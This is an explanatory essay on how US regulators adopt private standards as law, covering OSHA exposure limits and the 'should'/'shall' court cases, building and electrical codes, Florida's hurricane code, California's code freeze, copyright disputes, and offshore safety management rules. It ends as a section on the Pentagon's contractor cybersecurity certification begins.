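The ACGIH values leave out cost and feasibility, so these gaps do not show how far each legal limit should fall. California is a better comparison because its workplace regulator also sets binding limits and has to consider feasibility. It allows 10 ppm of toluene, 50 ppm of n-hexane and 1 ppm of carbon disulfide, which are between a tenth and a twentieth of the federal limits. It set the toluene limit in 2012 under state law rather than section 6(b), which suggests that the obstacle to lower federal limits is mostly procedural.

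OSHA has resorted to advising employers to consider limits other than its own. It publishes its limits in a table beside those of NIOSH and California, with links to the ACGIH values. It also requires the safety data sheet that comes with a hazardous chemical to list the ACGIH value as well as the legal limit. ACGIH revises its list annually, so employers see newer values but are not required to meet them. Many large companies have adopted stricter limits of their own. But ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports an undated survey of the trade magazine's subscribers, in which 85 per cent of safety staff used the OSHA limits and only 35 per cent used the ACGIH ones. Use of the ACGIH limits is probably lower among staff who don't read a safety magazine.

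In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA asked the public for more efficient ways to regulate chemicals. The old tables of exposure limits remain in force.

### How long a new standard takes

OSHA is slow to issue standards on other subjects as well as chemicals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the safety and health standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed a growing number of required procedures, strict review by the courts, and changes in the agency's priorities that pulled staff from one project to another.

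Other agencies also have to consult the public and defend their rules in court, but Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported from the same audit that OSHA's process takes about 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. A committee that revises its standard every five years could therefore publish a new edition before OSHA had finished adopting the previous one.

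The standard that took 19 years was on scaffolds. In Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, a GAO official named Moran said nobody had documented the reasons for the delay, so the auditors could not work out exactly what had happened.

### When "should" became "shall"

OSHA had already had trouble in court over scaffolds. In November 1974 Nick Laboa, an experienced repairman at Kennecott's copper smelter in Magna, Utah, hooked a plank to the side of a tank, more than ten feet up, to reach a leak. He fell, either from the plank or while climbing to it. OSHA cited Kennecott because the scaffold had no guardrails, and a judge fined the company $350.

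OSHA's regulation stated that guardrails "shall be installed" on platforms more than ten feet high. The agency had taken the sentence from a 1969 ANSI standard, where it read "should be installed". The ANSI standard defined "shall" as mandatory and "should" as advisory. In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corporation* (1977), the Tenth Circuit held that OSHA could not enforce the sentence. Congress had let the agency skip public comment only for standards on which the affected people already agreed, and they had agreed to the guardrail provision only as advice.

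In another dispute, about hydraulic cranes, the Secretary of Labor argued that every word of a private standard, even "shall", is voluntary until the government adopts it, so adoption should make all of it compulsory, as OSHRC's *Brown & Root, Inc* records. This argument overlooks that committee members vote on whether a provision is advice or a requirement. A manufacturer may accept guardrails as good advice but oppose them as a condition of meeting the standard, perhaps because they get in the way on some jobs. If the government then changes "should" to "shall", it can no longer claim that the manufacturer agreed.

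The Third Circuit reached the same result in 1978 for overhead cranes. ANSI's code stated that owners "should" modify existing cranes to meet its rules. OSHA changed this to "shall", then restored "should" ten weeks later but added a deadline. The court found that OSHA had meant the provision to be compulsory but had no power to make it so. Owners of cranes built before 31 August 1971 therefore did not have to follow OSHA's crane rules on covering exposed gears or enclosing live electrical parts, although ANSI's committee had made both mandatory for new cranes.

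Both courts pointed out that OSHA could impose the same duties through ordinary rulemaking. OSHA's rules for marine terminals, which FindLaw reproduces as they stood in January 2025, adopt only the provisions of an outside standard that use "shall" or other mandatory language. Employers can therefore tell which provisions they must follow, but the standards committee's advice, however useful, is not legally binding.

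### Trivial rules and old editions

OSHA could not edit the standards it copied without legal risk, so it also adopted provisions that had little to do with safety. The private committees had written for readers who were free to ignore a fussy clause, but after 1971 inspectors could issue citations under it. The agency's critics often mocked one provision about the shape of toilet seats. OSHA revoked hundreds of these rules in 1978, which required a formal proceeding because section 6(b) applies to repealing a standard as well as to making one.

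The purge of petty rules left merely old ones in place. In January 2025 the marine terminal rules still incorporated two pages of a 1959 safety code for powered industrial trucks, such as forklifts. OSHA's general rule on overhead cranes, which Bremer found to be out of date, cites an ANSI code from 1967. The agency can update references when it makes the effort, as it did in the same marine terminal rules, which list the 1989, 2003 and 2010 editions of the standard for protective goggles.

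When equipment meets a newer consensus standard that protects workers equally well, OSHA relies mainly on its inspectors to be lenient and record only a de minimis violation, which carries no penalty.

An employer who wants more certainty can apply for a variance under section 6(d), the Act's equivalence provision, and its employees have a right to take part in the process. Unlike an inspector's leniency, an approved variance gives the employer legal permission to use its method.

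Neither device helps where the old rule is too weak. A factory that keeps toluene at 20 ppm already complies with the limit of 200 ppm, so it needs no leniency. A factory at 150 ppm also complies, and OSHA cannot make it follow the newer recommendation by waiving fines for other employers. The policy on newer standards therefore works well enough for cranes and goggles, where the main risk is that an old rule will block a better design, but does almost nothing for exposure limits.

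### What the rush in 1971 achieved

The best argument for section 6(a) is what happened to the substances it did not cover. The 1989 rule would have set limits for 164 chemicals that had none, but the court struck it down, leaving them without limits again. A worker who breathes n-hexane is at least protected by a 500 ppm limit from 1968. If Congress had made OSHA justify each limit from the start, most of the 425 limits would probably not exist. Section 6(a) also extended limits that had applied only to government contractors to workplaces across the country within months.

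It is less clear how many injuries the first years of enforcement prevented. The economist Robert Smith found in 1979 that inspections in 1973 had reduced injuries at the plants OSHA visited, but he could not confirm an effect for the following year. W. Kip Viscusi, who compared whole industries in the same period, found no significant effect. Small fines like Kennecott's may partly explain these results, as may the many accidents that involve no broken rule. Neither study could measure the benefit of the exposure limits, since diseases from chemicals often appear decades later and seldom enter injury statistics.

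Congress set a deadline for adopting the 1971 standards but none for reviewing them, although nothing in the process required them to stay in force for fifty years. It also let OSHA use the fast adoption procedure for only two years, after which OSHA could not use it even to update standards adopted that way. Keeping the procedure permanently might have led OSHA to turn private recommendations into law too quickly. But ACGIH kept revising its list of exposure limits every year, and OSHA had no comparably quick way to consider the changes.

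## Building and electrical codes adopted by states and cities

American states and cities, unlike OSHA, can keep adopting new editions of private standards. They take most of their building and electrical rules from private organisations that revise their codes on a fixed schedule. Each government decides whether to adopt the latest edition, amend it or keep an old one.

### From a model code to a building site

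A model code is a set of rules that a private body writes in the form of a law so that a government can adopt it whole. The International Code Council (ICC), a non-profit, publishes the International Building Code, which most American jurisdictions use. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which covers wiring. Committees revise both codes every three years.

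*AB 306* (2025), an analysis of a building standards bill by the California Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development, describes how the state adopts a new edition of a model code. About twenty state agencies review the model code and propose changes to suit California. Expert committees and the public comment, and the California Building Standards Commission adopts the result. Cities and counties then have 180 days to file their own changes before the code takes effect on 1 January. The process starts more than two years before that date. A city may change the state's rules only to make them stricter, and it must declare that local climate, geology or topography makes the change reasonably necessary. Before 2025 the commission could reject a filing that lacked this declaration, but had no power to ask whether the declaration was true.

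Model codes also incorporate other standards. Philadelphia adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which requires steel pipe piles, the columns driven into the ground under a building, to meet ASTM standard A252. That standard allows the pipe wall to be at most 12.5 per cent thinner than its stated thickness. Judge Restrepo (2026), in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, uses A252 to explain how a private specification becomes city law. The 12.5 per cent limit is in neither Philadelphia's own text nor the International Building Code. A builder who violates the city's code can still be fined up to $300 a day per violation, according to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2024), in *For-profit company can republish ASTM standards incorporated by reference into law*.

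Static references keep a private committee's future revisions from automatically becoming law, but when one reference leads to another, as here, the delays add up. ASTM reviews each standard every five years, the ICC picks an edition of that standard for its code, and the city picks an edition of the ICC's code. By the time of Restrepo's opinion, ASTM had updated nine of the ten steel and aluminium standards in the case, but Philadelphia's law still referred to the old versions.

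### Six answers to the same question about wiring

NFPA's *National Electrical Code* page describes the code as "enforced in all 50 states". This is true only if the count includes states that leave adoption to cities and counties. The *NEC Adoption List* kept by Mike Holt Enterprises, a company that trains electricians, showed the following in early December 2026.

| Edition adopted statewide | Number of states |
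|---|---|
| 2026 | 10, including Washington from 31 December |
| 2023 | 18 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2017 | 1 (Tennessee) |
| 2008 | 1 (Indiana, for commercial buildings) |
| None | 6 |

The District of Columbia was still using the 2014 edition. Adoption varies even more than these figures show, because some statewide adoptions cover only certain buildings. Alabama's applies to state buildings, schools, hotels and cinemas. Indiana uses the 2017 edition for houses and the 2008 edition for commercial buildings. Many governments also amend the text, usually to make it stricter, according to Electrical Contractor's *Risky Business*.

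States adopt new editions of the National Electrical Code at different speeds. NFPA released the 2026 edition in August 2025, according to EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC*, and Massachusetts put it into force in April 2026. Pennsylvania moved to the 2020 edition in January 2026, when two later editions were already available. Oklahoma kept the 2014 edition until September 2021, then adopted the next three editions at intervals of exactly one year, according to the State of Oklahoma's *National Electrical Code Adoptions*.

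Some delay comes from officials checking whether new requirements are worth their cost, but this doesn't have to take years. A Minnesota committee was finishing its cost review of the 2026 edition in January 2026, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC Committee draft minutes* (2026). The edition took effect there in August.

Communities also adopt structural codes unevenly. FLASH, a non-profit group that campaigns for safer homes, reports in *No Code. No Confidence* (2021) that 69 per cent of the communities assessed as facing floods, high winds, tornadoes or earthquakes lacked current codes for resisting them. FLASH blames local leaders who put short-term needs ahead of long-term investment.

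### What Florida's statewide code achieved

*The Case for Adopting Building Codes* (2023), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), projects that modern codes will reduce American property losses by $132 billion between 2000 and 2040. Researchers can study actual losses in Florida, which replaced differing local rules with a single strict code shortly before several hurricanes struck.

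Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992 and exposed two decades of poor construction and lax enforcement. At the time, 67 Florida counties and more than 400 municipalities shared responsibility for building rules, according to *The Florida Building Code Story* by the International Code Council (ICC). The state based its 2001 Florida Building Code, which took effect in 2002, on the ICC's model codes. The code required stronger connections between roofs and walls, thicker roof decking and, in some areas, windows and doors that withstand flying debris.

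The best-known estimate of the benefit of Florida's statewide building code comes from *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018), which compares insured wind losses from 2001 to 2010 for homes built before and after the code. *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions* (The Journalist's Resource), which describes a 2017 draft, reports that the data covered about one in eight Florida homes. The researchers also accounted for the speed and duration of the wind in 18 tropical storms, so that they would not credit the code for lower losses caused by weaker wind.

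They found that the code reduced losses by up to 72 per cent. In *Building for Disaster*, published in The Regulatory Review, they explain that this figure combines two effects: homes built to the code suffered 53 per cent less damage and were less likely to produce a claim. The published study estimates that each extra dollar of construction cost avoids $6 in losses, and that the extra cost is recovered in about eight years.

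The benefit-cost ratio depends heavily on the data and assumptions. The researchers report values from 2.67 to 7.93 for different samples, and the 2017 draft reported 2.37 over fifty years, based on an added cost of $3,254 for an average house. All of these ratios are above one, even though none includes avoided deaths or injuries. But *Building code economic performance under variable wind risk*, which also used insured losses in Florida, found that the code's benefits did not cover its costs if builders chose the more expensive way to protect windows and doors.

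The share of the 72 per cent that is due to the code is harder to determine. Houses built under it were also newer, with less worn roofs. Construction had already improved after Andrew. In a University of Florida study reported by Claims Journal (2005), homes built from 1994 to 2001 did better than older ones, though worse than homes built under the statewide code. Florida also had reason to tighten inspection as well as the rules, and comparing houses by date of construction counts any effect of stricter inspection as an effect of the code.

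To account for the age of homes, David Wolf and Takeuchi's *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?* compares those built just before and just after the code took effect. The study covers Hurricane Irma in 2017 and more than a million homes in eight counties. Wolf and Takeuchi trained software to recognise the blue tarpaulins that owners spread over broken roofs, and also counted homes as damaged if their owners soon applied for roofing permits. Kyoto University's *Assessing hurricane wind damage from above* (2026) reports that homes built under the code were about 22 per cent less likely to suffer wind damage, and that the damage was about 27 per cent less severe. The average added cost was about $4,930.

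These effects are much smaller than 72 per cent, partly because satellite pictures miss small tarpaulins. In the one county with drone photographs for comparison, satellites found only about 6 per cent of the tarpaulins in the second-smallest quarter by size. Visible roof damage from one storm is also a different measure from ten years of insurance payments. Still, the closer comparison better isolates the effect of the 2001 code. It is safer to read the 72 per cent as the difference between houses built in Florida before and after 2001.

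For wind damage, at least, adopting a strict code mattered far more than keeping up with every revision. Wolf and Takeuchi also found that the 2004 edition further reduced the chance of damage by about 1.6 percentage points in counties that had used a weaker code before 2002. The 2007 and 2010 editions had little or no measurable effect, because by then there was not much wind damage left to prevent. *Building Performance in SW Florida During Hurricane Ian (2022)*, a report by the insurer-funded research institute IBHS, reported no structural wind damage in 455 houses built to the modern code.

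None of the Florida studies measures how many builders would have followed the same rules voluntarily. Research on wildfires comes closer, because California made fire-resistant construction compulsory in some places and not in others. Baylis and Boomhower (2026), in *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, measured the mandate's effect by comparing homes across places and construction dates. NBER's *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (2022), a summary of their earlier draft, reports that homes built after 2008 under the statewide wildfire codes were 40 per cent less likely to be destroyed in a fire than homes built in 1990. Neighbouring homes also survived more often, since fire spreads from house to house. The draft, as quoted in The Lever's *Protecting Homes From The Next Climate Firestorm*, attributes low voluntary use of these measures to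 market failures rather than poor value. Owners who pay for a fire-resistant roof get no payment from the neighbours it protects, which is a good reason to make the roof compulsory.

### California's six-year freeze

In June 2025, California passed Assembly Bill 130 with the state budget. The law bars most new state and local building standards for housing from 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031. According to the California Building Standards Commission's *Information Bulletin 25-03* (2025), cities may keep existing amendments, adopt emergency rules to protect health and safety, and require "home hardening", meaning protection against wildfire. A narrow exception also covers some local measures that encourage all-electric homes.

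The state had already adopted its 2025 code, which took effect in January 2026 as planned, so the freeze preserves a recent edition. On the usual schedule, the next edition would take effect in January 2029, but most of it will not apply to housing. The same law also lets a developer with an approved model home design keep building it to the old standards in that jurisdiction for ten years, unless the design changes substantially. A design approved in May 2031 could therefore produce houses built to the 2025 code until May 2041.

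Supporters of the freeze wanted to make housing cheaper. The committee analysis cites an estimate that fifteen years of code changes had added $50,000 to $100,000 to the upfront cost of a single-family house. The estimate comes from companies that stood to gain from the freeze, and it leaves out what owners save on energy and repairs. But the analysis fairly criticizes how California counts costs. Each agency assesses only its own changes and nobody adds them up, so requirements that look affordable individually may be unaffordable together.

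Its criticism of the pace of code changes is stronger. California updates its code every three years and issues amendments halfway through each cycle. In March 2025, officials were already planning workshops on amendments to a code that would not take effect for another nine months. Many building projects take longer than 18 months, so agencies could be writing the next rules before projects built under the last ones had produced any real costs or results to learn from. AB 130 addresses this by permanently restricting what agencies can propose between the three-yearly editions, according to the commission's *2025 Legislative Changes*.

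The January 2025 fires in Los Angeles, which destroyed more than 13,000 homes and apartments, made the bill more urgent. The National Association of Home Builders' *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025) cites a report that the authorities had issued fewer than 100 rebuilding permits for over 1,200 applications. A freeze on future standards spares those owners a redesign but does not speed up the processing of their applications.

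Environmental groups objected that the original bill made no exception for green building standards, including rules on appliances that emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The state's association of building officials also opposed it. The wider safety argument is that houses built during the freeze could keep any resulting weaknesses for decades. FLASH had made a similar argument in Florida in 2017 against bills that it believed would weaken the code adopted after Hurricane Andrew.

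Florida's results partly support both sides. The 2007 and 2010 editions added little measurable protection against wind, which suggests that a state with a strict, recent code can skip an edition at modest risk. But Florida discovered that its older rules and inspections were inadequate only after a disaster. California's exception for emergencies would help after such a discovery. It is less suited to gradual improvements, such as in earthquake resistance, because the commission must agree that an emergency exists and approve the standard by a two-thirds vote.

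### Who owns the text of the law

A builder has to follow the edition of the building or electrical code that the city adopted, and the private body that wrote the code may charge for a copy. Courts have been deciding for more than twenty years whether anyone else may publish these adopted codes.

Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, posted a model building code that two small towns had adopted as law. Its publisher, the Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI), which later became part of the International Code Council, claimed that he had infringed its copyright. In *Veeck v. SBCCI* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled 9-6 for Veeck. SBCCI kept its copyright in the text as a model code, but anyone could copy the text as the law of those towns. The majority distinguished this from a law that merely refers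 to an outside standard, so the ruling left most incorporation by reference unsettled.

Later courts have relied on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), ASTM and two other standards bodies had sued a non-profit group that posted their documents online. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that fair use covered the posting of 184 standards that governments had incorporated directly into law. The court did not hold that the standards had lost their copyright. In 2024, the EU's highest court also ruled on free access to standards.

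ASTM's lawsuit against UpCodes tests whether a business can do the same. UpCodes, founded in 2016, lets anyone with an account read building codes for free and sells extra tools to subscribers. In April 2024 it posted the ten ASTM standards that Philadelphia had adopted through the International Building Code. ASTM asked for an order to take them down while the case continued. A lower court refused, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision on 7 April 2026.

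Restrepo counted it in UpCodes's favor that ASTM publishes standards to describe the best current methods, while UpCodes publishes whichever edition is legally binding, even if ASTM has replaced it. The court also accepted that UpCodes needed to copy whole documents. For example, A252 labels one of its tables non-mandatory, but a builder needs the table to work out the thinnest pipe wall the law allows.

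The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, from a group that represents copyright owners, objects that the judges gave too much weight to UpCodes' stated mission. The court acknowledged that ASTM and UpCodes both serve architects, engineers and builders who want to comply with the law. In NFPA's separate case, a federal trial court in California found in 2024 that UpCodes uses free content to attract people and turns some of them into paying customers. Restrepo gave that finding little weight because the California court had different evidence and was considering a different kind of motion. The 2026 ruling is preliminary, and ASTM could still win with better evidence of harm.

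Standards bodies have asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let them keep copyright in a standard that becomes law if they let the public read it free online. In 2024 the bill won a majority in the House of Representatives but failed because it was considered under a fast-track procedure that required two-thirds. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. NFPA already offers free online access to the electrical code, so it would have to change little to meet the condition. The bill would make it easier for homeowners to look up a rule, but it would also help standards bodies stop others from reproducing the rule in a searchable collection of local law.

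The standards bodies argue that sales pay for the committees, staff and review behind each edition, and that free copies would leave governments with fewer or worse standards to adopt. Sales of standards bring in about 70 per cent of ASTM's revenue, which gives the argument some support. But the Third Circuit had no figure for how much of that comes from standards that are part of the law. ASTM showed that some people connected with its subscribers had used the free copies, but not that any subscribers had cancelled. Sales of older editions also fell significantly once ASTM updated them, which suggests that many customers want the latest edition rather than the legally binding one.

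That reasoning fits ASTM better than a publisher of model codes. ASTM sells standards to many industries, and an engineer may want its latest advice whatever the law requires. A builder in Philadelphia needs the 2018 International Building Code because the city adopted it, so a free copy competes more directly with the ICC's main product. To judge the threat to the ICC and NFPA, courts would need their sales by edition from before and after free copies appeared. Income from sales also gives a publisher a reason to issue new editions often, whether or not builders have had time to learn from the last one. Governments could instead pay for public access when they adopt a code, using some of the money they save by not writing it themselves, but the committees that write the codes would then depend on public budgets.

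## Offshore drilling: an industry safety management practice made mandatory

In 2010, American regulators turned an industry document on managing risk in offshore oil operations into a binding rule. Unlike a building code, which tells a builder what to build, the rule is management-based. It tells companies how to manage risk and leaves them to work out most of the precautions themselves.

The document is Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), first issued in May 1993 by the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that also publishes technical standards for the oil industry. The regulations use the third edition, *Recommended Practice for Development of a Safety and Environmental Management Program* (2004).

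### What the practice asks for

RP 75 is mainly for operators, the companies in charge of drilling or production on an offshore lease. It recommends that each operator analyse the hazards of its facilities, write operating procedures, train its workers, maintain critical equipment, prepare for emergencies, investigate accidents and audit the whole programme.

Another element, called management of change, deals with the risks of altering something that works. Suppose an operator replaces a pump with a more powerful one. Before starting it, the operator should check whether the pipes and relief valves can take the higher pressure, update the drawings and instructions, and tell the crew. RP 75 does not set a pressure limit or specify which pump to buy.

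It also leaves much of the management to the operator's discretion. Managers should review the programme "at intervals" they choose, and human factors "may be considered" in its design. Contractors, who do much of the work offshore, do not need a programme of their own.

An API committee on drilling and production was responsible for the text, and three other trade associations helped develop it. The foreword also names the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the federal regulator, but the sentence is so garbled that the agency's role is unclear.

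### How voluntary use declined

In 1990, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed federal inspections of offshore platforms. Officials then encouraged companies to adopt safety management programmes voluntarily, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* (2012).

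Voluntary adoption of RP 75 seemed to work at first. In 1998, operators responsible for 98 per cent of production in federal waters reported having a programme, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the rule that later made RP 75 binding. By 2006 the figure had dropped to about 60 per cent. In 2009, after sixteen years of encouragement, only 54 per cent of operators had a programme, and some of those programmes left out parts of RP 75. The 2009 figure counts companies rather than production, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier two, and part of the drop between 1998 and 2006 may reflect companies that stopped reporting.

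In May 2006, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) asked the public to comment on options ranging from keeping the programmes voluntary to making them compulsory. Four of the eight comments it received preferred to keep them voluntary, according to its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas*. After studying 33 accident panel investigations and 1,443 other incident analyses, the agency proposed in June 2009 to require only the four elements it connected with most accidents: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and equipment maintenance. Most commenters still wanted the programmes to stay voluntary.

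### From advice to duty

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on BP's Macondo well off Louisiana. The explosion killed 11 workers and led to what Safety+Health's *Final rule requires oil rig safety management systems* calls "the largest man-made ecological disaster in U.S. history". The regulator, by then reorganised and renamed, published its final rule on 15 October. The rule incorporated all of RP 75 instead of requiring only four elements, and gave operators until 15 November 2011 to comply.

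Investigators had not yet established the cause of the blowout, so the rule could not have been designed to address it. The agency's cost estimates also suggest that the blowout did not happen for lack of a programme. Of 130 operators, 60 had no programme and 22 had only part of one, but all 13 of the most active operators already had one. BP was among the largest producers in the Gulf of Mexico, so it was very probably one of the 13. The mandate mainly affected smaller companies, although the disaster had raised doubts about how well a large company's programme worked.

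RP 75 was written as advice, so the agency added a sentence to the regulation: "If any incorporated document uses the word 'should', it means must". Courts had stopped OSHA from making the same change without public comment. The offshore regulator did hold a comment period, but converting every "should" caused a practical problem. RP 75 states, for example, that management "should consider" setting up procedures for communicating about safety. If "should" means "must", managers are legally required to consider the procedures, and an inspector would struggle to prove that they had not.

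The agency put similar wording into a companion rule on drilling, which covered many more documents. The National Ocean Industries Association (NOIA, 2013) posted comments objecting that the wording would turn more than 14,000 optional provisions in 80 API standards into requirements. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government*, an API official put the number at about 80,000. Even the lower figure is far more provisions than an agency could have reviewed one by one in the six months after the blowout.

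The regulator withdrew the wording from the drilling rule in 2012 and from the safety management rule in April 2013, according to the Federal Register. Much of RP 75 therefore seems to be advice again. Operators' firm obligations come mostly from the agency's own regulation, which restates each element of RP 75 with "must" and sometimes goes further. For example, it requires managers to review the programme at least once a year rather than whenever they choose.

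The agency was not always careful with its own wording either. Under the 2010 regulation, operators "should assure" that they resolve the recommendations of a hazards analysis. The analysis does little for safety until someone acts on those recommendations, but on its face this wording was only advice, because the conversion clause applied only to incorporated documents.

### Independent audits and the right to stop work

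The 2010 rule required an audit within two years and at least every three years after that, but let an operator use its own qualified employees as auditors. The 2013 rule, from the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), requires an accredited outside firm. The audit team's leader must be independent of the operator, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SEMS II Rule Mandates Stop Work Authority* (2013).

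BSEE incorporated three more documents on the details of auditing from the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry organisation. The Center had written them for its member companies working in deep water, so BSEE added a line to its regulation saying that "deepwater" means all depths and "member companies" means all operators.

The 2013 rule also gives everyone on a facility, including contractors, the authority and responsibility to stop work that poses an imminent danger. The operator must make clear who has the final say on safety at any given time, involve employees in the programme and tell them how to report unsafe conditions to BSEE. In 2010 the agency had introduced a requirement that was not in RP 75, for job safety analyses, and it tightened this in 2013. In these analyses, a crew lists the steps of a task, the hazards of each step and the precautions to take.

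The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement estimated that complying with the 2010 rule would cost operators $14.5 million to set up and $78.4 million a year to maintain. The annual cost includes $21.7 million for the 13 most active operators, who were presumably spending much of that already. Paperwork accounts for $41.4 million, more than half of the annual cost. The agency did not estimate the value of preventing accidents, but noted that one underground blowout in 1987 had cost $274 million. The rule would have to prevent an accident of that size about every three and a half years to pay for itself, leaving aside inflation, smaller accidents and the value of lives saved.

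### What an inspector can check

An inspector can easily check that the paperwork exists. Operators must keep records of each reviewed change for two years and of each audit for six years. A supervisor must approve a job safety analysis before work begins, and the operator must keep a copy at the job site, so a missing or unsigned copy is a clear violation.

It is much harder to tell whether the analysis made the job safer. The agency assumed that supervisors would approve six analyses a day for each operator, at ten minutes each, or 284,700 a year across all operators. A supervisor might sign last week's analysis of a crane lift without noticing that today's load is heavier. The record would look the same as one for an analysis the crew had discussed carefully. The inspector could learn more by watching the lift and questioning the crew, but only for the few jobs under way during the visit.

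Stop-work authority is harder still to verify. An inspector can confirm that the operator has a written policy and has trained its workers in it. But if nobody has stopped a job all year, that could mean either that no job was dangerous enough to stop or that workers were afraid to speak up.

Besides checking records, the agency can ask operators to demonstrate their programmes on site. It can also order extra audits at the operator's expense, and expected to order about 26 a year. Operators that break the rule can face a citation, a fine or, in serious cases, the loss of their right to operate in federal waters. If an operator finds a fault through its regular audit and submits a schedule for fixing it, the agency considers this before issuing a citation. This leniency is sensible because operators would otherwise be paying for audits that could be used to penalise them.

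One commenter on the 2013 rule wanted operators to carry out an independent, anonymous survey of their safety culture at least every three years. Such a survey might have shown whether workers felt free to stop a job. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for possible future guidance or rulemaking.

### The National Academies' reviews

The agency had said it did not want the programmes to become a paperwork exercise, and it asked the National Academies how to tell whether the programmes were effective. The Transportation Research Board's *Interim Report on the Effectiveness of Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, released in June 2011, presented nine methods. The final report in 2012 recommended a "holistic" approach. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC committee urges BSEE to modify safety practices* (2012), this would combine inspections, audits by operators and BSEE, performance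 indicators and a whistleblower programme.

Using several methods makes sense because each can reveal something the others miss. A whistleblower can report that crews sign forms without reading them, which an audit of the forms would not show. The report also urged BSEE to seek a "step change in safety culture", but it is far easier for a regulator to make a company keep records than to change what its managers care about.

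A second review, the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. offshore oil and gas inspection program* (2021), advised BSEE to shift effort from inspecting every platform toward the riskiest operators, and to pay more attention to outcomes. Outcomes are a good guide to the risk of common injuries such as falls, but not of blowouts, which are so rare that a badly run company may go many years without one.

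In 2023 the Academies found that the industry had improved since Deepwater Horizon, but that progress was uneven and critical gaps remained in managing systemic risk, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*. The Academies counted the safety management mandate itself among the improvements, so their finding is not separate evidence that the mandate reduced accidents. New drilling rules, a regulator devoted to safety and industry-funded equipment for capping deepwater wells were introduced in the same years and could also have reduced accidents. A better test of the mandate would compare how accident rates changed after 2011 at the 60 operators that previously had no programme and at those that already had a full one.

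### An edition from 2004

The American Petroleum Institute published the fourth edition of RP 75, *Safety and Environmental Management System for Offshore Operations and Assets* (2019), in December 2019, but the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) has not adopted it. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 August 2026, updated 40 references and added 23, but still lists the 2004 edition of RP 75. Most of the documents in that rule concern measuring oil and gas volumes, and only nine concern safety.

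Unlike its predecessor, the 2019 edition applies to contractors as well as operators. It also gives more guidance on managing risks where several companies work together and includes detailed expectations about human performance. The regulator justified its 2010 mandate by arguing that human factors, rather than equipment failures, caused most accidents. Yet its rules still incorporate the earlier edition, under which human factors "may be considered".

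The old reference probably does less harm here than it would in a design rule. A company can generally follow the 2019 edition and still comply if its programme covers everything in the regulation. BSEE's rules also let companies ask to use other procedures or equipment that are equivalent. BSEE expects about 1,527 of these requests a year and estimates that updating the standards in 2026 will reduce them by only 15. But a contractor that has no programme, or an operator that does the minimum, has no legal duty to follow the newer edition. BSEE said in 2013 that it was considering whether to require programmes from contractors, so adopting the new edition would mean deciding that question too.

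### Whether the industry wrote its own law

Both RP 75 and the documents on how to audit it came from industry organisations. The foreword to the 2004 edition lists no union or environmental group among those who helped. Critics can therefore object that oil companies wrote the law that governs them. The usual reply is that only the companies had the knowledge, and the Oil & Gas Journal column defends borrowing standards as a way to draw on industry expertise.

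The reply is convincing about individual platforms, because an operator knows its own equipment and crews far better than an inspector does. That is a good reason to make the operator write its own hazards analysis. The reply is less convincing about the list of elements that every programme must contain. OSHA already had a rule on managing dangerous chemical processes, and BSEE found that rule's elements "very similar" to those of the offshore programme. BSEE preferred RP 75 because it was written for offshore work, but OSHA's rule had shown that a public agency could write such a list.

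Another problem with the objection is that the industry did not want this law. API and two other trade associations argued that forcing companies to rewrite their programmes would not prevent accidents. By 2010 companies had used RP 75 for 17 years, so the regulator was imposing a practice that had already been tried.

However, a committee that expects its advice to become law has a reason to write "may" instead of "should". The regulator says it had argued publicly for a mandate since 1993, so the committee had some warning even when it wrote the 2004 edition. When it wrote the 2019 edition, it knew that the previous one was law. The 2019 edition describes itself as not "prescriptive or limiting", which may simply be good management advice. Before adopting it, BSEE would need to check whether any of that flexibility weakens a duty that operators have now.

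## The Pentagon's cybersecurity maturity model

The offshore regulator first let oil companies audit their own safety programmes and later made them hire outside auditors. The US Department of Defense planned the same change for its suppliers' cybersecurity, then suspended it four months before outside assessment was due to become a general condition of winning contracts. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

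About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and many keep sensitive military information on their own computers, where foreign governments try to steal it. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking that these companies protect the information as their contracts already require.

### Contractors who vouched for themselves

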